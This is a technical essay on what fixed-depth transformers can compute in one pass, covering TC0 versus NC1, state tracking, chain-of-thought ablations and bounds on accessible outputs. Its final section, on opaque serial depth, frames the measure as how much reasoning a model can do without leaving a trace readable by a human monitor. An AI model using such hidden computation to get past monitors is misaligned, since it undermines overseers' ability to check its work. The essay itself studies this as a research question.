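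In November, both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that theorists had long expected to be true. VP contains families of polynomials that algebraic circuits, which add and multiply, can compute with polynomial size, and VNP contains the permanent. Anthropic showed that algebraic circuits need at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) gates to compute the permanent, a number that grows faster than any polynomial. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow warns that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones, and that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, including TC0 and NC1.

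OpenAI then showed that the exponent of matrix multiplication, the power of n that governs how many steps it takes to multiply two n × n matrices, is 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2, so here the experts had been too optimistic about algorithms. The lower bound covers arithmetic circuits, and Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), points out that no such proof exists yet for Boolean circuits.

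The same paper did contain a result about Boolean circuits, though *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI had noticed it. The result is a lower bound for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. Earlier lower bounds for problems of this kind were only linear in n, while the new one is n times some power of log n. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) provides a computer-checked proof of the step from the paper's own model to ordinary circuits.

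This is a notable advance on a question from the 1970s, but it doesn't bring a proof of TC0 ≠ NC1 much closer. The wire argument needs a bound of n^(1+ε), which grows faster than n times any power of log n. The bound must also be for an NC1-complete problem, but element distinctness is in AC0, because a shallow circuit can compare all the pairs at once.

### What remains of a bound on attention

Some limits on how fast attention can run depend on SETH, the strong form of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), but the limits on what one pass can compute do not depend on ETH. SETH is the conjecture that for every ε above zero there is a clause length k for which no algorithm can solve k-SAT with n variables in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. SETH implies ETH, so if ETH is false, SETH is false too.

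In 2022 Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde proved that self-attention needs time quadratic in the input length unless SETH is false. Their proof relies on the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to decide, given two lists of n vectors of 0s and 1s, whether some vector in the first list has a dot product of zero with some vector in the second. If SETH is true, no algorithm can solve this in n^(2−ε) steps, for any ε > 0, once the vectors have somewhat more than log n entries.

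Attention could solve the problem as follows. Each vector in the first list is multiplied by −C to make a query, and each vector in the second becomes a key with value 1. Orthogonal pairs then score 0, and all other pairs score −C or less. An added dummy key scores −C/2 against every query and has value 0. With C = 4 ln n, softmax gives an output close to 1 for a query that has an orthogonal partner, and at most 1/n for one that doesn't. A much faster way to compute attention would therefore give a much faster way to find orthogonal vectors.

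This second step is still valid, because it never used SETH. But SETH was the main reason to think that orthogonal vectors is hard, and that reason is gone. As Fortnow notes, the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true, so attention may well need quadratic time. Anyone who wants to use the bound now has to assume directly that orthogonal vectors is hard.

Even refuting the conjecture might change little. If the exponent for attention fell from 2 to 1.9992, as it did for the three-number problem, attention over a million tokens would take about 1 per cent less computation, before counting the overhead of a more complicated algorithm.

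### How much to discount a conditional bound

In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch reports that of his four favourite hardness assumptions, Unique Games held, while ETH, 3SUM and APSP failed. Applying that failure rate to TC0 ≠ NC1 would be a mistake.

A single algorithm can refute a false belief in hardness, while confirming a true one takes a lower bound, which is usually much harder to find. False beliefs therefore tend to get settled first, which makes theorists' record so far look worse than their judgment is. The refuted beliefs were also about quite precise bounds, such as n² or 2^(cn), and two of them were refuted by tiny margins. Any number of such small improvements would not refute TC0 ≠ NC1, since that would take a circuit of polynomial size and constant depth.

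Gasarch also finds it more convincing that a problem is hard when solving it would solve a whole natural class, as with P and NP, and he regrets having no such argument for the three-number problem. The cup problem does have one, because a TC0 circuit for it would put all of NC1 in TC0. But NC1 is a small class, so this collapse would be less surprising than P = NP. Expectations about such limits have also been wrong before. The cup problem is NC1-complete because of a theorem David Barrington proved in the 1980s, which surprised many who had expected programs with so little memory to be unable even to compute majority.

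Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability of P ≠ NP at 97 per cent before the refutation of ETH, 95 per cent after it, and 96 per cent after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. Somewhat more doubt seems right for TC0 ≠ NC1. The figures below are judgements, since nobody knows how to calculate them.

| Claim | What it assumes | Suggested discount |
|---|---|---|
| A constant-precision model cannot compute parity in one pass | Nothing unproved | None |
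| A narrow L-layer decoder cannot chain L lookups | Nothing unproved | None |
| A fixed-depth model cannot track five cups in one pass | TC0 ≠ NC1 | 5 to 10 per cent |
| A fixed-depth model cannot chain rules in one pass | TC0 ≠ P | Under 5 per cent |
| Attention cannot run in n^(2−ε) steps | Orthogonal vectors is hard | About half |

A forecaster who would give a forecast about the cups a 60 per cent probability if TC0 ≠ NC1 were certain should therefore count on the theorem to support about 55 per cent. The other conditions will usually lower the figure by far more than these five points.

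Doubt about the conjecture weakens the theorem's support for the limit, but models could still struggle in practice even if the conjecture is false. A proof that TC0 = NC1 might rely on circuits as impractical as the new 3-SAT algorithm, which would leave real models no better at tracking cups. Fortnow makes a similar point about P and NP in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two might differ while existing solvers handle the cases people care about.

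Forecasts that rest on the same conjecture all lose their support if it is false. Ten NC1-complete tasks do not provide ten independent chances of being right about TC0, because if one of them had a TC0 circuit, all ten would.

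## Deciding whether a task lies beyond the limit

If TC0 and NC1 differ, the one-pass limit applies to every NC1-complete task, but a forecaster still has to show that a particular task is NC1-complete. This requires defining the task formally by specifying what counts as an input, the right answer for each input, and what grows as inputs get longer.

A task is in TC0 if a fixed number of parallel rounds of looking up, counting and adding can solve it. To show that a task is beyond TC0, theorists use a reduction, a simple translation that turns every instance of a problem they already think is hard into an instance of the new task. The translation must itself be shallow, or it might solve the hard part of the problem itself. For example, turning every cup puzzle into a debugging puzzle would show that debugging is at least as hard as tracking cups. The reverse translation would show only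 that debugging is no harder than tracking cups, so a shallow circuit might still be able to do it.

### Tasks with a known class

| Task | Class | Does the TC0 bound exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two n-digit numbers | AC0 | No |
| Counting the 1s in a string (and so parity and majority) | TC0 | No |
| Sorting n numbers | TC0 | No |
| Multiplying or dividing n-digit numbers | TC0 | No |
| Adding n numbers modulo 60 | TC0 | No |
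| Tracking swaps of four objects | TC0 | No |
| Tracking swaps of five objects | NC1-complete | If TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Evaluating a Boolean formula, such as (true OR false) AND NOT true | NC1-complete | If TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Checking whether two-way roads connect two towns | L-complete | If TC0 ≠ L |
| Checking whether one-way roads lead from one town to another | NL-complete | If TC0 ≠ NL |
| Finding the best average reward in a Markov decision process | P-complete | If TC0 ≠ P |
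| Checking whether a grammar supplied with a sentence can generate it | P-complete | If TC0 ≠ P |
| Planning with actions that change a list of true-or-false facts | Complete for polynomial memory | Yes |

Most of the harder entries appear in lists by Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024), and in *Olmo Hybrid*. A "no" in the last column means only that this bound does not rule the task out.

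How hard planning is depends on how the task is formalized. In a Markov decision process, each action leads to the next state with set probabilities, and the goal is to maximize average reward. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in this model is P-complete, but that very fast parallel algorithms exist if each action has only one possible outcome. Both results assume that the input lists every state. If the input instead describes a state by n true-or-false facts, there are 2^n possible states, and planning becomes so hard that it provably lies outside uniform TC0.

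Even specialists' lists of hard problems need checking against each problem's exact definition. Both lists by Merrill and his co-authors describe solving linear equations, finding x with Ax = b, as P-complete, but the P-complete problem also requires that no entry of x is negative. Without that condition, the task is in NC, so it cannot be P-complete unless NC equals P, although it is probably still outside TC0.

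A better algorithm can also show that a task belongs to a smaller class than previously known. Checking whether two-way roads connect two places was not known to be in L until 2004, when Omer Reingold found an algorithm that uses little enough memory. Researchers found uniform TC0 circuits for division only in 2001. In *Corrigendum to “Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication”*, Hesse, Allender and Barrington (2014) withdrew part of a corollary they had presented as obvious, but not the theorem on division.

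### Why failures at multiplication are no evidence

Multi-digit multiplication is in TC0, though it also looks like a task that needs many steps in sequence, since people work digit by digit and carry as they go. A circuit can write down all the shifted copies of the first number at once, one for each 1 in the binary form of the second, and then add them with the same constant-depth adder that the proof about attention uses. When a language model gets multiplication wrong, as in the failures that *Faith and Fate* (2023) made well known, the TC0 bound therefore cannot be the reason.

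Multiplication lies outside AC0 (lecture notes, Indian Institute of Science, 2015). If we write n bits into one long number, with about log n zeros between neighbours, and multiply it by a number that has 1s at the same spacing, one block of digits in the middle of the product contains the count of 1s among the original bits. The last digit of that block is their parity. Since AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, they cannot multiply either. So a constant-precision model that rounds after every addition cannot multiply numbers of every length in one pass, though the log-precision bound does not rule it out.

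### Five cups and n swaps

Five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. Swapping the cups at places 1 and 3, then those at places 3 and 5, moves the ball to place 5. Making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to place 3. Because order matters, counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to find the ball.

If a clock's minute hand starts at 12 and moves forward n times, each time by a whole number of minutes, its final position is the sum of the n numbers modulo 60. The order of the moves doesn't matter here, so a circuit can add all the numbers at once, and its depth is the same for ten moves as for a million.

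Tracking five cups through n swaps doesn't require n steps in sequence. Two swaps in a row have the same effect as a single rearrangement of the cups. There are only 120 rearrangements, so a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries can combine any two. A circuit can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and continue until one rearrangement is left. For a million swaps, this takes 20 rounds. The problem is therefore in NC1, and Merrill and colleagues' description of it as "inherently sequential" is a little misleading. If TC0 ≠ NC1, the circuit's depth has to grow with n, but growth like log n is enough.

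### Barrington's theorem

Theorists show that tracking the cups is as hard as any problem in NC1 by using a result from Barrington's doctoral thesis, *Bounded Width Branching Programs* (1986). Barrington proved that polynomial-length programs that remember only which of five states they are in can solve exactly the problems in NC1. The proof turns the gates of a circuit into moves of the cups. A true statement corresponds to rotating all five cups in a fixed way, and a false one to leaving them where they are.

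UMass' *Lecture 17* gives two suitable rotations. Move A sends the cup at place 1 to place 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Move B sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. Doing A, then B, then A in reverse, then B in reverse takes the cup that starts at place 1 to 2, back to 1, then to 5 and finally to 3. Following the other cups in the same way shows that the sequence sends 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1, which is again a rotation of all five.

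This sequence can act as an AND gate. Suppose we perform A and its reverse only if a statement x is true, and B and its reverse only if a statement y is true. If x is false, only B and its reverse are left, and they cancel. If y is false, A and its reverse cancel. The cups therefore move only if x and y are both true. A NOT gate only requires adding the reverse of the full rotation at the end. The cups then return to their places if the statement is true and move if it is false. AND and NOT gates can be combined to make OR gates.

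Each gate produces either a rotation or no movement. Relabelling the places turns any rotation of five cups into any other, so one gate's output can be converted into the rotation the next gate needs. Each level of gates makes the sequence at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth c log₂ n becomes a polynomial number of moves, at most 4^(c log₂ n) = n^(2c). Each rotation takes four swaps, so swaps are the only moves needed. A shallow circuit that could track the cups could therefore evaluate every circuit in NC1.

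The construction fails at the first gate with the clock, because moving the hand forward by a and b and then back by a and b always returns it to where it started, so the AND gate could never output "true". With four cups, such a sequence can move some of them, but nesting it three levels deep always leaves every cup in place. Mathematicians call a system of moves solvable if nesting to some fixed depth always leaves everything in place, and TC0 circuits can track any solvable system of fixed size. This is why the table puts four objects in TC0 and five beyond it.

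The number of possible states does not explain the difference. Merrill and colleagues compare three systems with exactly 60 states each: the clock, the 12 even rearrangements of four objects combined with a five-position dial, and the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. (A rearrangement is even if it takes an even number of swaps.) Only the five-object system is NC1-complete. But the transformers they trained needed more layers for longer sequences on both the four-object and five-object systems, even though the four-object system is in TC0. So a failure that gets worse with length does not show that a task is outside TC0.

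A transformer's success on a task is somewhat more informative than its failure. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest training a transformer on a problem whose complexity class is uncertain. If the transformer generalises perfectly to instances harder than those it was trained on, that hints that the problem is in TC0.

Barrington's theorem is also why so much research uses permutations. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out that any other state-tracking task in this family can be converted into tracking permutations of five objects, so one simple task can represent them all.

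### From one wrong answer to accuracy

In the theorist's sense, a circuit fails at a task if it gets even one input wrong, so it can fail and still do well on a test. There are more than 10^177 sequences of 100 even rearrangements of five objects, and a circuit that got one in a million of them wrong would score 99.9999 per cent.

To connect the theory to scores, He and colleagues define a task as a right answer y(x) for each input x together with a probability distribution over inputs of each length n. The ceiling of the task at depth d and size n^s is

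shallow_n(d, s) = the highest probability that C(x) = y(x),

where C can be any circuit with at most that depth and size, x comes from the task's distribution, and the circuit may use random bits. The definition has to fix d and s first to rule out lookup tables large enough to answer everything. He and colleagues then distinguish three degrees of seriality.

- A task is inherently serial if no family of shallow circuits is right on every input.
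- It is average-case serial if there is a fixed share ε > 0 such that, for every d and s, the ceiling is at most 1 − ε once n is large enough. Every shallow circuit then fails on at least that share of inputs.
- It is maximally serial if, for every d, s and k, the ceiling is at most b + n^(−k) once n is large enough, where b is the accuracy of guessing.

Only average-case and maximal seriality limit measured accuracy, because accuracy is an average over the input distribution, which inherent seriality ignores. Suppose the person moving the cups mostly pretends to move them, so nearly every sequence has at most three real moves. A shallow circuit can find those moves by counting, look up their combined effect, and be right almost every time. The task is still inherently serial, because sequences with many real moves remain possible. Likewise, if each pair of towns has a direct road with probability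 one half, the answer "connected" is nearly always right for a large road network, although the general problem is L-complete.

Nothing shallow beats guessing on random even rearrangements of five objects, because anyone can disguise a particular sequence as a random one. To find the combined effect of g_1, …, g_n, draw random rearrangements h_0, …, h_n and replace each g_i by

h_(i−1)^(−1) · g_i · h_i.

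In the product of the new sequence, each h_i except h_0 and h_n cancels with its inverse, which leaves h_0^(−1) · (g_1 ⋯ g_n) · h_n. The new sequence is completely random, and removing h_0 and h_n from its product gives the answer to the original question. He and colleagues show that repeating this with fresh random choices and comparing the answers turns any shallow circuit that does noticeably better than guessing into one that is right on every input.

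Miles and Viola (2012) had already proved hardness of this kind in *Shielding circuits with groups*, while studying how to protect a circuit from an attacker who learns something about the signals on its wires. Both results are conditional. He et al. assume that shallow circuits fail at every large enough input length. This is slightly stronger than the usual conjecture, TC0 ≠ NC1, which guarantees failures only at infinitely many lengths.

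The same conclusion holds if the task is only to find the ball, where a guess is right one time in five. Exactly 12 even rearrangements put the ball in any given final place. A circuit that found the ball with probability above 1/5 could pick one of those 12 at random and identify the whole arrangement with probability above 1/60, which would exceed the ceiling.

| Moves, each chosen at random unless stated | Guessing | Ceiling for long inputs | Degree |
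|---|---|---|---|
| Clock with 60 positions | 1/60 | 1 | None |
| Even rearrangements of four objects, with a five-position dial | 1/60 | 1 | None |
| Even rearrangements of five objects, nearly always with at most three real moves | Varies | 1 | Inherently serial |
| All 120 rearrangements of five objects | 1/120 | 1/60 | Average-case serial |
| The 60 even rearrangements of five objects | 1/60 | 1/60 | Maximally serial |

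With all 120 rearrangements, the ceiling is twice the guessing rate because a shallow circuit can eliminate half the candidates. It does this by counting the odd moves, since the result is odd exactly when that count is odd. In general, if a shallow circuit can narrow the answer down to m candidates, the ceiling is at least 1/m. Multiple-choice tests offer many such ways to narrow down the answer.

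The degree of seriality also depends on numerical precision. If each number has a constant number of bits and "shallow" means AC0, the parity of random bits is maximally serial, and the proof relies on no unproved conjecture. At logarithmic precision, parity is not serial at all.

A completeness result by itself shows only that a task is inherently serial, and only if the relevant complexity classes differ. Forecasting a score also requires showing that the task is hard on the inputs the test will use. For the cups, disguising one sequence as another shows this, but most tasks have no such trick.

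### Tasks without an agreed formal version

Writing software, proving theorems and following a plot have no agreed formal version. A request for software is usually in ordinary language, many programs would satisfy it, and people may disagree about whether a given program does. Circuit classes, by contrast, consist of problems with a definite right answer for each input.

Theorem proving does have a formal version, which is to decide, given a statement and a length n, whether the statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols. This problem is NP-complete, so it lies outside TC0 if TC0 ≠ NP. But it covers every possible statement, while mathematicians choose statements they find interesting and have some hope of proving. The same result would also suggest that mathematicians cannot prove theorems, so it is a poor basis for forecasting what machines can do.

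Researchers have had more success with the narrower approach of showing that a real activity contains the cup problem. Merrill and colleagues showed this for tracking the pieces on a chessboard. They put a black rook and four black queens side by side on the top row and found a sequence of twelve moves that swaps two of these pieces, while a white piece steps back and forth to use up White's turns. Any list of cup swaps can then become a list of chess moves, and the rook ends up back in its corner only if the first cup ends up back in its place. The moves are legal if we ignore the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw.

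The proof needs a notation that gives only the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. Standard chess notation also names the type of piece, which may make tracking easier. The result also covers only following a game, not playing it well. An ordinary board has finitely many positions, so in principle a fixed table could list the best move in each, and complexity classes place no limit on the task. On boards of unlimited size, finding the best move takes exponential time, as Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981. A forecaster who says "chess" could therefore mean an NC1-complete task, a trivial one or one that is provably outside TC0.

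How hard a story is to follow also depends on its wording. Merrill and colleagues describe five people who each hold a coin and trade in pairs, which is the cup problem in words. They also report that an earlier test of whether models can track objects through a text uses a format that is not NC1-complete. If every sentence names an object and its new location, for instance, a reader only has to find the last sentence that mentions the object. A novel usually repeats names in this way, so following its plot may need much less tracking than the coin puzzle.

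Video tasks can also be formalised, with some added assumptions. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that tracking five objects on screen is NC1-complete if the image size is fixed and each object moves so little between frames that it can match only one object in the next frame.

Code is the most natural case, because a line of Python can swap two variables. *Olmo Hybrid* extends the cup problem to a task closer to real programming. Five variables hold positions in a long list of bits, the program swaps the variables many times, and the model must give the bit at the position the first variable ends up holding. This is at least as hard as tracking the cups. The complexity class of "running code" depends on which programs are allowed. With a fixed number of true-or-false variables and no loops, the task stays in NC1. If the number of variables can grow with the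 program, a list of assignments such as "c = a and b" is a Boolean circuit, and evaluating it is P-complete.

*Debugging code world models* (2026) tests language models that predict how a program's variables change as it runs. Its benchmark represents rearrangements of five objects as Python assignments that update all the variables at once. The code is deliberately simple so that tracking errors aren't confused with other weaknesses, such as trouble with text strings. This makes the task's complexity class clear but removes most of what programmers find difficult about code.

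## Turning the limit into a number for a real model

Every deployed model has a maximum input length, so in principle a large enough lookup table could give the right answer to every input the model accepts. The TC0 bound alone therefore doesn't rule out any ability for a particular model, even perfect tracking of the five cups.

Nobody could build the full table, which would need more than 10^177 entries for sequences of 100 even rearrangements of five objects. But much smaller circuits can compute the same result, such as the one that combines neighbouring moves in pairs. More generally, because there are 60 possible moves, a table of 60^k entries can combine k moves into one. Applying this table to every group of k moves at once, then repeating the process on the results, combines k^r moves in r rounds.

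| Moves combined at once | Entries in the table | Rounds for a million moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,600 | 20 |
| 3 | 216,000 | 13 |
| 4 | 12,960,000 | 10 |

The feed-forward networks of large models have tens of thousands of units, which looks like enough to combine moves in pairs. Combining a million moves this way takes about 20 rounds, so a model with 100 layers has five layers for each round. It might therefore track a million moves in one pass even if TC0 ≠ NC1. To predict where a real model will fail, a forecaster needs constructions with explicit constants, or measurements.

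### How many layers a given length needs

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, asked how long an input a transformer of a given depth can handle. They built transformers for all regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. Tracking the cups is a problem of this kind. The construction combines neighbours in pairs and needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for n symbols, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 32 layers it handles 64 symbols, and with 80 layers 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, because it skips the rounding.)

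Merrill and Sabharwal also built a transformer that decides whether one-way roads lead from one town to another. It first records which towns have a direct road between them. Each later round joins pairs of routes already found, which doubles the length of the routes it can find. For n towns this takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, so 32 layers are enough for 128 towns and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. They call the 80-layer limits "practically unbounded", which is true only of depth. The construction would run out of space for parallel work long before it ran out of layers, because it also needs n³ filler tokens to check every possible midpoint of every route. That is about 2 million tokens for 128 towns and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion.

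These figures are lengths that some setting of the weights can certainly handle. A model won't necessarily fail beyond them, and a cleverer construction could raise them.

Adding width helps much less than adding depth. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that, if TC0 ≠ NC1, a fixed-depth transformer can track the cups only if its width grows faster than any polynomial, because a transformer of polynomial width stays in TC0.

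They then measured both effects by training transformers on 100 million sequences of even rearrangements of five objects, up to 1,024 moves long. The models had to give the running result after every move. For each model, they recorded the last position at which accuracy was still at least 95 per cent, and they kept the best of several training runs. One series had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, and the other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. With d layers, width w and a tracked length of n, the fitted lines were

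d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 and n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7.

Adding about five layers doubled the tracked length, while doubling the width added only about seven moves. Both lines give about 23 moves at 6 layers and width 512, where the two series meet. At 24 layers, the depth line gives 313 moves. According to the width line, a 6-layer model would need a width of about 7 × 10^14 to track that many.

That last figure extrapolates much too far from four widths, and the theory doesn't support it. Merrill and Sabharwal write that width must grow exponentially with length, but their theorem shows only that it must grow faster than any polynomial. The table argument suggests that much less than exponential growth would be enough. Six rounds of combining three moves at a time cover 729 moves, with tables of 216,000 entries. So the width line describes the results of training small models, and replacing depth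 may take less width than the line implies.

The depth line also gives more moves than the construction guarantees. At 24 layers the construction guarantees only 16 moves, about a twentieth of what the trained models managed. If the line held for deeper models, it would give about 1,000 moves at 32 layers and about a million at 80, though nobody has tested either.

This exponential gain from depth depends on the task. Cup moves can be combined in pairs because any two moves amount to a single move. No comparable shortcut is known for chaining rules of the form "if A and B, then C", where even a depth that grows like a fixed power of log n is not enough unless NC = P. The obvious method applies one round of rules per layer, so doubling the layers would only double the length of the longest chain of inferences, whereas it would roughly square the number of cup moves. If new models are somewhat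 deeper, they should therefore handle much longer sequences of cup moves but only slightly longer chains of rules.

### Where small transformers collapse

He and colleagues ran a similar experiment with shallower models and got different constants. They too supervised the running result at every position, so too little training signal does not explain the failures. On the five-object task, 2-layer models collapsed at 16 moves and 4-layer models at 64, while 8-layer models were still right 88.6 per cent of the time at 64 moves.

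They also measured how far into a sequence each model kept the running result correct. This distance hardly depended on the sequence's total length.

| Layers | Moves tracked by He and colleagues | Moves on Merrill and Sabharwal's depth line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 | 13 (extrapolated) |
| 4 | About 30 | 17 (extrapolated) |
| 8 | About 110 | 31 |

The two studies differ by a factor of more than three at 8 layers on the same task. They trained their models differently and defined success differently, so neither set of constants is a property of transformers in general. In the measurements of He and colleagues, doubling the layers nearly quadrupled the tracked length, which looks more like quadratic growth than exponential growth. But three data points are too few to establish the shape of the relation, particularly as the last is close to the longest sequence they used, 128 moves.

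They then trained models to write out the running result after each move before answering, and these models scored 100 per cent at every length up to 128. When He and colleagues replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the 1.7 per cent expected from guessing. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also needed the chain. At 32 moves, they scored 71 to 80 per cent with their chains and 1.4 to 1.9 per cent without.

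He and colleagues conclude that their results "meet what our theorems predict exactly", but the data don't support "exactly". They prove that accuracy without the content of a chain cannot exceed the task's ceiling. Any score at or below the ceiling is consistent with that, so the theorems don't predict a particular score.

Erasing the chain also reduced accuracy to chance on the clock with 60 positions, where the ceiling is 100 per cent. It had the same effect on the five-object task at 8 moves, which a four-layer model can track without a chain. These models failed because they had learned to rely on their chains, and they would have failed in the same way if TC0 equalled NC1.

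More evidence points to training as the cause. On the four-object system with a five-position dial, models without chains scored 25 per cent at 128 moves, although the ceiling is again 100 per cent. Counting the moves gives the dial's position and narrows the arrangement to four candidates, so these models seem to have learned to count and then guess among those four. He et al. also attribute this gap to training.

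They also trained models to write down only every k-th running result, and accuracy stayed at the guessing rate for all the shortened chains. Depth can't explain the failure when the chain records every second result, because the model then has to combine only two moves per step, and a four-layer model can track about 30 in one pass.

The best evidence for the theory is that the collapse came at longer sequences in models with more layers. This would happen if each layer adds a limited amount of sequential work, but it doesn't show that the trained models reached the greatest length their architecture allows.

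### The same test on large models

He and colleagues also gave the five-object task to Qwen3, a family of open-weight language models, using versions with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They presented the task as an object turning between orientations, and listed the effect of every rotation in the prompt. With its full chain of thought, the largest model answered correctly 62 per cent of the time after four rotations and 29 per cent after eight. Without a chain of thought, or with filler in its place, no model scored above 3 per cent at any length.

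A depth limit is unlikely to explain failure at four rotations, since a two-layer transformer trained on the task tracks about eight. Without a chain of thought, the Qwen3 models did equally badly on the clock task, which needs only addition. They may have had trouble reading the rotation tables, or may never have learned to apply them without writing out the steps. Whatever the cause, a general-purpose model can fail on sequences far shorter than its layers would allow.

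Nobody knows the ceiling for ordinary mathematics problems, so the experiment can only measure how much these models rely on their chains. When filler replaced the chains, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest Qwen3 model lost 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. The Qwen3 model lost 82 points on the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder American competition.

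He and colleagues interpret the accuracy that remains without a chain of thought, 13 to 33 per cent on MATH-500, as the share of problems the models solve without serial computation. It is safer to treat it as a minimum for what one pass can do, because a model trained to think at length may answer badly when it has to answer at once. The largest model had the highest score without a chain of thought.

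Other changes to the chain suggest that in the final pass the model mostly reads off an answer it has already written. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling the tokens was as bad as erasing the chain. When the Qwen3 model kept only the first half of its chain on the 2024 AIME problems, it got 33 per cent right, and the answer already appeared in that half for 38 per cent of the problems. With three quarters of the chain, the figures were 60 and 68 per cent.

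### How many outputs a prompt can select

Another kind of bound gives a number for a particular model without relying on any conjecture. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, call a sequence of tokens accessible if some prompt makes the model produce it when it always picks the most likely next token. They let the prompt consist of m arbitrary vectors with d entries each, including vectors that match no real token. If every entry lies between −r and r, and the model can't distinguish values closer together than ε, it can tell apart at most

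(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

prompts, and so it has at most that many accessible sequences. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^n sequences of length n. Some of them must therefore be inaccessible once

n > m · d · ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V.

For a model with 4,096 entries per vector, 16 bits per entry and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the limit is about 3,900 output tokens per prompt vector. Beyond this limit, the share of possible sequences that some prompt can produce shrinks very fast, because each extra token multiplies the number of possible sequences by the vocabulary size while the number of prompts stays the same. This could explain why models reproduce a text perfectly up to some length and then fail abruptly.

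Meyer and colleagues tested the formula by optimising prompt vectors until a model produced a chosen text, and found it accurate to within a factor of 10. According to *The Expressivity Limits of Transformers*, an earlier version of their paper, the tests covered models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families.

The result is a limit on information, not on reasoning. A prompt made of ordinary tokens carries only the information in those tokens, so any deterministic program that turns m tokens into n tokens must miss some outputs when n is greater than m. The formula doesn't rule out copying, because a prompt that contains the text to copy is at least as long as the text. A second result from Meyer and colleagues does apply to copying. It shows that a transformer with finite precision has only finitely many accessible sequences, however long the prompt is. But the argument also covers any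 other network whose internal values are bounded and imprecise, so it gives a forecaster no reason to expect a different architecture to do better. It matters most for forecasts about reproducing long, arbitrary texts, and very little for those about mathematics or programming.

### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to compare models, because a layer can do more sequential work in one design than in another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposed counting elementary operations instead. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do between two points that people can read, such as tokens in its chain of thought. The Google DeepMind researchers wanted to know how much a model can work out without leaving a trace for a human monitor, but the same number also measures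 how much sequential work fits into one pass.

The calculation represents the network as a circuit. Each gate can add or multiply two numbers, take the larger or smaller of two, or apply a simple function to one number. Each gate counts as one step. Adding m numbers takes log₂ m steps, rounded up, because the circuit adds them in pairs.

Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

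1. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, which takes 2 steps.

2. In the second hidden layer, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (1 step), adds the results in pairs (2 steps) and applies the ReLU (1 step), for a total of 4.

3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them (2 steps), which makes 3.

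The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. In their calculation, T is the number of tokens in the context.

| Model | Depth of one pass | At the maximum context length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

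Depth depends on the context length here because the gates take only two inputs, whereas the majority gates of TC0 can add any number of values in constant depth. Doubling the context adds only 20 steps to the largest model's 11,662. Model size has a larger effect, but depth grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest and 2.6 times the depth.

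These figures are upper bounds. The definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network, and finding that circuit is probably intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead measured the circuit that follows directly from the network's design, and a shallower one may exist. The steps in these figures are also not steps of reasoning, since multiplying two vectors of 4,096 numbers and adding up the products already takes 13 of them.

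Proving that Gemma 3 27B must fail at a task in one pass would require showing that every reasonably small circuit for the task is deeper than 11,662. Such proofs are far out of reach because nobody has shown that any problem in P needs a depth that grows faster than log n, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20. So opaque serial depth is useful for comparing architectures, but we can't yet use it to show that a given model will fail at a given task.

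The definition also has to exclude lookup tables, which would make almost any function shallow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do this by requiring the circuit's size to be polynomial in the number of parameters. The finite-size objection applies here too, because for a single network, some polynomial in its parameter count is larger than any given circuit size, so the requirement excludes nothing.

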